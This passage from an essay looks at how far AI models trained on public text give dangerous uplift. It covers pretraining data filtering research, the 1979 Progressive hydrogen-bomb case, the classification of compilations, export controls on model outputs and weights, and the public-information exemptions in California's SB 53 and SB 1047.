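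O'Brien's team concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. It is less than a thousandth of the text used in the original training, and someone able to do a little further training could probably do more. They think the harder part may be getting good text to train on. The collection they used, along with its test questions, had cost its creators over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise. This counts against the claim that public facts are easy to obtain. If gathering and sorting the public documents on one subject costs that much, a model that has already learned from them saves its users a lot of work.

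The data processing inequality helps to explain why filtering works. Let D⁻ be the training data after filtering. Then

I(θ; W) ≤ I(θ; D⁻)

If θ is the outcome of an experiment and the filter has removed every document that bears on it, the right-hand side is zero. No model trained on the remaining text, however large, can do better than chance at predicting θ. Supporters of the no-new-information argument use the inequality to argue that a release is harmless, but it also explains how a developer can make a release safer by filtering the training data.

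In practice, a filter may miss some relevant documents, and models can sometimes infer a hidden fact from scattered hints, as they did with City 50337. A strong enough model might also use textbooks that the filter left in to work out some of the missing conclusions.

### Later filtering experiments

Later work has supported the main finding and made its weak points clearer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The paper warns that this trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a handful in the prompt. The largest model tested had around 7 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has over 400 times as many.

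*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling as the critical difficulty. In one example, a filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it removed were relevant. The paper proposes steering knowledge of a subject into particular weights during training so that the developer can delete them afterwards. Methods like this can still work when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples, because related knowledge tends to collect in the same weights.

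*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression, which trains the model during pretraining to predict certain medical text poorly. In a very small model, with 113 million weights, suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore even without a filter, and combining the two did so with less loss of general performance. Medicine is a convenient subject for such experiments because researchers can work with real text safely. It also shows a drawback of filtering, since the same knowledge is useful to doctors.

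O'Brien's team also tried to improve on removal by training models on deliberately false biology. This failed because the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly by teaching them enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

### When the facts are a search away

Documents filtered out of a model's training data remain on the internet. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could draw on it without having learned the subject in training.

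This is what the theorem would lead us to expect. An answer A now depends on the weights and on the supplied document x, so the limit becomes

I(θ; A) ≤ I(θ; D⁻, x)

and the document restores whatever the filter took away. A model that can search the web can fetch x for itself.

Filtering is one of the few protections that partly survive the release of a model's weights, even though it covers only what the weights contain. Some people argue that it is pointless because a model can look up the missing facts, so its developer needs other safeguards to stop it from using them, and those safeguards make the filter unnecessary. This argument has some force for a closed model, because the developer can monitor conversations and control what the model may search, but much less for an open-weight model, whose users control both. O'Brien's team did find that one safeguard added after training stopped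 filtered models from using a supplied abstract. It complemented the filter, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a different reply in a footnote. They write that when a model could find a dangerous fact with a search tool, it probably gives people limited uplift, because they could use the tool themselves. This is LeCun's argument applied to a model with the dangerous facts removed.

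The argument holds for the questions in their experiment, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Such a reader doesn't need a model to find the answer. The argument is less convincing for problems whose answers are spread across many papers, or are in one paper that a novice would not recognise as the right one. Zhang's control group had search engines and plenty of time but still answered only about one question in twenty correctly, evidently because they did not know what to search for or what the results meant.

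But Zhang's participants used ordinary models, which presumably had both the stored facts and the skill of finding and explaining things, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. A trial could separate them by giving one group only the internet, a second group the internet and a filtered model, and a third group the internet and the same model without filtering. If the filtered-model group did as well as the unfiltered-model group, the stored facts would be adding little, and filtering would offer little protection against someone with an internet connection. If the filtered-model group did no better than the internet-only group, the stored facts would account for most of the uplift, even though they were all public.

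## How the law treats assembled public information

In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine said the article contained only public material, but the government argued that a collection of facts can be secret even when the individual facts are not. The same disagreement has since come up in American rules on official secrets, privacy, exports and AI.

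### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished the article in February 1979 for *The Progressive*, a political monthly. The managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin gives this history in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

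The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. The definition covers data from any source. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

Morland and the editors said any diligent person could find the same information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. They also relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. American courts are especially reluctant to allow a "prior restraint", an order that blocks a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

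The government made two arguments. The first was a factual claim that the article had a core nobody had published before. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article. The second was that the government could censor even public information if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. On that view, a court should compare the practical effect of the new article with the effect of everything already in print.

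Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government on 26 March. He relied mainly on the factual argument, finding that the article contained vital concepts he could not locate in public sources. He also gave weight to how Morland had assembled the material. He found that some of the restricted material had appeared in scattered places, but that Morland's account was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than any of those sources. Morland had needed skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make the correct guesses. Warren compared this with how the physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, a calculation very few of the magazine's readers could have done.

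Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work, but he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement. He also doubted that the information was easy to get, since only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. That is weak evidence, because his own opinion says that a bomb requires a large industry and a team of talented scientists. A shortage of either could have kept the number at five even if the full design had been public.

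Warren decided the case by comparing two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage press freedom, but the damage would be reversible. If he wrongly allowed it, he might contribute to a nuclear war. People who worry about open weights make a similar argument, that a developer can delay publishing a model but cannot take it back after publishing it.

Warren also found that public sources suggested several possible designs but that none correctly described the American one. Suppose there were eight designs, all equally plausible to someone who had read everything in print. Learning which was right would then provide log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A writer with only public sources could supply those 3 bits by working out from known physics that the other seven would fail. Otherwise the writer must have guessed or learned something that was not in print.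 Morland said that all his sources were unclassified, but unclassified information, such as a scientist's answer to a reporter's question, may be unpublished.

The lawsuit probably supplied some of the missing information. Readers would have had little reason to trust the physics in a freelance writer's magazine article until the government sued to suppress it and a judge called it accurate.

### How the case ended

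The defendants soon returned to court with evidence that the secret was already public. Officials had declassified two government reports by mistake, and the reports had been on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed the essential concepts. Newspapers and magazines had also printed hints.

In June the same court issued a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), refusing to lift the order. Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, even though anyone could have read them at the library for several years. He noted that the library had removed them as soon as the error was discovered, and he couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them.

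Warren dismissed the press reports for a different reason. He saw a marked difference between specifying the concepts that matter and mentioning many that may or may not matter. A reliable summary helps a reader by singling out the ideas that matter. One article containing only the right idea is much more useful than a pile of articles containing that idea and a dozen wrong ones, at least to a reader who cannot tell which idea is right.

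Other people then published what the government was trying to keep secret. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979.

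According to the encyclopedia, the appeals court vacated Warren's order. The published entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, dated 1 October, gives the outcome only as "dismissed". Either way, no higher court decided whether an assembly of public facts can be secret. Later judges may cite Warren's reasoning, but it does not bind them.

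The Argonne letter is the best evidence for the magazine's side, because it suggests that the pieces were in print. But trained physicists wrote it, and they already knew from a lawsuit that there was something to find. The letter doesn't show that a less expert reader could have picked out the same sources.

### Secrets made of unclassified parts

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear matters. For most other official secrets, presidents set the rules by executive order. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies as secret and that the separate items don't already reveal. An earlier order contained the same clause. The Federation of American Scientists quoted it when reporting that the Navy had told its officials to pay more attention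 to compilations. NASA repeats the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 1203.302* (2013).

Some specialists in secrecy think it is largely a mistake to classify compilations of unclassified information. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter of a classification manual based on a 1992 article, argues that if nobody protects the items, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. It gives the example of the Defense Department, which left the titles of secret research projects unclassified but classified lists of them because a list showed where research was heading. In 1976 a federal court ordered the department to release every unclassified title, and the department gave up and released the whole list.

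The chapter also shows how hard it is to decide when a collection of unclassified facts should be classified. Suppose the location of any one missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is secret. It is unclear whether an official should classify a list of 23 silos, or of 498.

Another argument in the chapter is that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, by definition, so releasing any number of them does none either. This would follow if the total damage were always the sum of the damage from each item, but two items can together reveal something that neither reveals alone, as a coded message and its key do.

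The chapter's answer to such cases is what it calls the keystone principle, which requires officials to classify at least one of the pieces if the whole picture is secret. This is good advice while the government still holds the pieces, but it doesn't help when every piece is already on the internet, as is the case for a model trained on public data.

The chapter applies its rule only to compilations whose compiler adds nothing of substance, such as a table of distances between cities that a clerk could make from public road maps. It does not apply the rule when an expert chooses which items to include or adds critical comments. It notes a similar distinction in trade secret law, which lets a company protect a combination of publicly known parts if the combination is unique and gives the company a competitive advantage.

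A language model can compile facts as a clerk would, for example by gathering ten boiling points into a table. It can also do an expert's work, such as choosing between two contradictory papers. If it chooses well, its answer contains a judgement that a collection of the papers would lack.

The executive order has little direct effect on AI companies, because it covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. The Atomic Energy Act's definition has no such limit. As worded, it could make a model's correct answer about nuclear weapon design secret even if no government document was in the training data.

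### Practical obscurity

The Supreme Court faced a related question about privacy in 1989, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A journalist and a press organisation had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, a summary of his arrests, charges and convictions. The Freedom of Information Act entitles people to many federal records, but it exempts law enforcement records whose release could unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. The requesters argued that the man had little privacy left to invade, since police and courts had already made the individual events public.

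All nine justices ruled against them. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, contrasted the records someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country with a computerised summary in one place. The man had an interest in keeping the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records, which the summary would destroy. Stevens also observed that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the summary if it had been freely available.

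That observation shows that the journalists would have needed much more effort to find the records themselves than to write to the FBI, not that they could never have found them. This difference mattered to the Court. LeCun treats it as unimportant when he says that people can get a model's knowledge from Google.

Obscurity that depends on effort disappears when the effort gets cheaper, as it did for the forum users whom Lermen and colleagues identified.

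The ruling covers only what the government must hand over on request. It does not limit what private people may assemble and publish, so someone who visited every courthouse in the country could print the results without breaking any rule the Court laid down.

### What the export rules leave out

Export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as goods, with explicit exceptions for public knowledge. In the United States, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that under either set of rules, sharing controlled information with a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United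 States.

The EAR exclude "published" information, which is information available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Information on public websites can qualify. The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", but only if it became available through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research whose results are ordinarily published. SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models* reports that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen countries coordinate their export controls, also generally exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research.

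These exclusions exist partly because a government cannot keep information from foreigners when anyone can read it. They therefore don't imply that public information is harmless.

According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, many model outputs repeat public information and so qualify for the exclusions. But the article gives three reasons why others may not:

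- A model can combine scattered public information, or extrapolate from it, to produce controlled information that no single source contains.
- Some training data may never have met the legal definitions, especially the narrower one in the ITAR.
- An answer to one person's question is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model that gave it.

The point about individual answers adds the least, because it matters only when an answer contains something new. Discussing a published fact in private does not make it unpublished. But the point does prevent a developer from arguing that everything a chatbot produces is public merely because the chatbot is.

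If a military specification is on a website but was never released through any of the channels that the ITAR accept as making information public, a model that copies it out word for word may be giving away controlled data. In that case, the law would treat the model's answer as new, although it contains only what anyone with a browser can already read.

The point about combination matters most, but it is open to the objection that *The Progressive* made in 1979. Information that is absent from every source may still be implied by all of them together. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly write that, in biology, models trained entirely on public datasets can generate insights that may count as new controlled information. This is not independent support, since two of the three work at the Law Reform Institute, the organisation behind the Just Security article. Both articles give a plausible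 reading of the rules, but the agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on the question when Just Security published its article.

The Law Reform Institute also tested publicly available models from four leading American developers by asking them about several categories of military equipment. It worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which items the ITAR cover. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards. They have not disclosed the categories, to avoid helping anyone repeat the test for harmful purposes.

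The institute describes the result as a proof of concept. The test did not measure how often the models produced such information, and nobody tested the answers by building anything from them. This is a serious gap because a specification that looks controlled to a lawyer can still be useless to an engineer. Just Security's account reports no comparison with what the same questioner could have found with a search engine, so it gives no estimate of uplift. It also does not explain how the testers checked that the information had not already been published.

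The article argues that when a company runs a model for its users, the company is the exporter, because it decides who gets access. The article leaves out open-weight models. If someone abroad downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer, the developer has sent them the weights but not the model's answers, so the legal question is how export rules treat the weights.

### Published and unpublished weights

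In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of some AI model weights for the first time. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were publicly released.

The exclusion depended on what the developer did with the weights, not on the training data. A company that had trained a large model on only public web pages might have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer abroad, while a company that had trained one on private laboratory notes could have posted the weights online for everybody. Someone who accepted the no-new-information argument would favour roughly the opposite, freeing the first model and worrying about the second.

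The Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The department therefore had no dedicated control on weights when it told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that the company needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An article in Lawfare described the licence requirement as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

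Both models were closed, and the legal dispute was about whether answering a prompt counts as exporting the model. According to the Harvard Law Review's essay, it probably does not. The regulations control the "release" of technology, which normally means handing over the technology itself, and a user who types a question never sees the weights. The department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the essay compares this to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Skilled people can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone object code as giving them the source code.

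This distinction also matters for training data. By the standard of the data processing inequality, anyone who has a file counts as knowing whatever could be worked out from it. The export rules do not apply that standard to software, so it would be odd to apply it to public text and treat a conclusion as already published because someone could, with enough effort, derive it from published papers.

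According to the essay, giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. But the same regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed. If that exemption covers weights, a developer may need a licence to send them to one foreign customer but does not need one to publish them worldwide.

The day after the government ordered controls on Anthropic's models, its competitor Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available across borders. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

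*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials in Washington suggested controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones. These disputes were mostly about commercial advantage and hardly touched on the argument about public data. The Tech Policy Press article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open and closed models alike should have to reduce risks. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them,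 but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

An American law against publishing weights would also raise the constitutional question from 1979 again. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they also describe restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. If courts treat weights as speech, the government will have a harder task than it had with Morland. Warren could read the article and decide what a foreign government could learn from it, but because a judge cannot read a file of weights, he or she would have to predict what people will ask the model and how well it will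 answer.

### California's exemption

California's law on advanced AI, *California SB 53* (2025), comes closer to the no-new-information argument than any of these rules. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if it could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. One such risk is that the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

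The definition excludes risks from a model's output if the public can already get the same information "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model. Under this law, a foundation model is any general-purpose model trained on a broad range of data, whatever its size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exemption among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

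An earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar exemption. It would have excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the large models it covered. SB 53's exemption instead depends on whether the public version of the information resembles the model's version.

Suppose forty published papers each contain one fact needed for a dangerous project. The papers use different technical vocabularies, and three contain mistakes that only a specialist would notice. A model turns them into one clear page with the right facts in the right order.

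The better reading of SB 53 is that its exemption does not cover the page. The exemption requires a substantially similar form, and forty papers with three mistakes among them are not much like one correct page. A developer could argue that the page is exempt because every true sentence on it is in some paper, but then the words about form would have almost no effect. SB 1047 would probably have given the same result for a different reason, since an ordinary person could download the papers but could not reasonably get the answer out of them.

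The two versions differ in other cases. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

| What is available without the large model | Exempt under SB 1047? | Exempt under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear page on a popular website | Yes | Yes |
| One specialist article that a beginner could not find or follow | Probably not | Probably |
| Forty papers that nobody has put together | Probably not | Probably not |
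| The same answer from a small open-weight model | Probably | No |

SB 53 has a weakness in the case of the specialist article. If a model repeats such an article closely, the exemption probably applies, even though the beginner would never have found the article. The search-engine group's poor scores in Zhang's trial suggest that this could matter. However, if the model explains the article in simple terms and helps when the beginner's first attempt fails, its output may no longer be substantially similar to the original.

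SB 53 is the stricter of the two in the last row. It does not count any foundation model as a public source, so a developer cannot excuse a new model by pointing out that last year's open-weight model gives the same answer. This prevents risk from building up over a series of releases that each look harmless compared with the one before. SB 1047 excluded only the large models it covered, so a small model could have counted as a public source.

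Even SB 53 has a loophole. Someone could ask a model for the page that summarises the forty papers and post the answer on a website, where the public could read it without using a model. The law does not specify whether a web page written by a model counts as "a source other than a foundation model". If it does, then once one model's dangerous summary has been posted, every later model that repeats it could be exempt.
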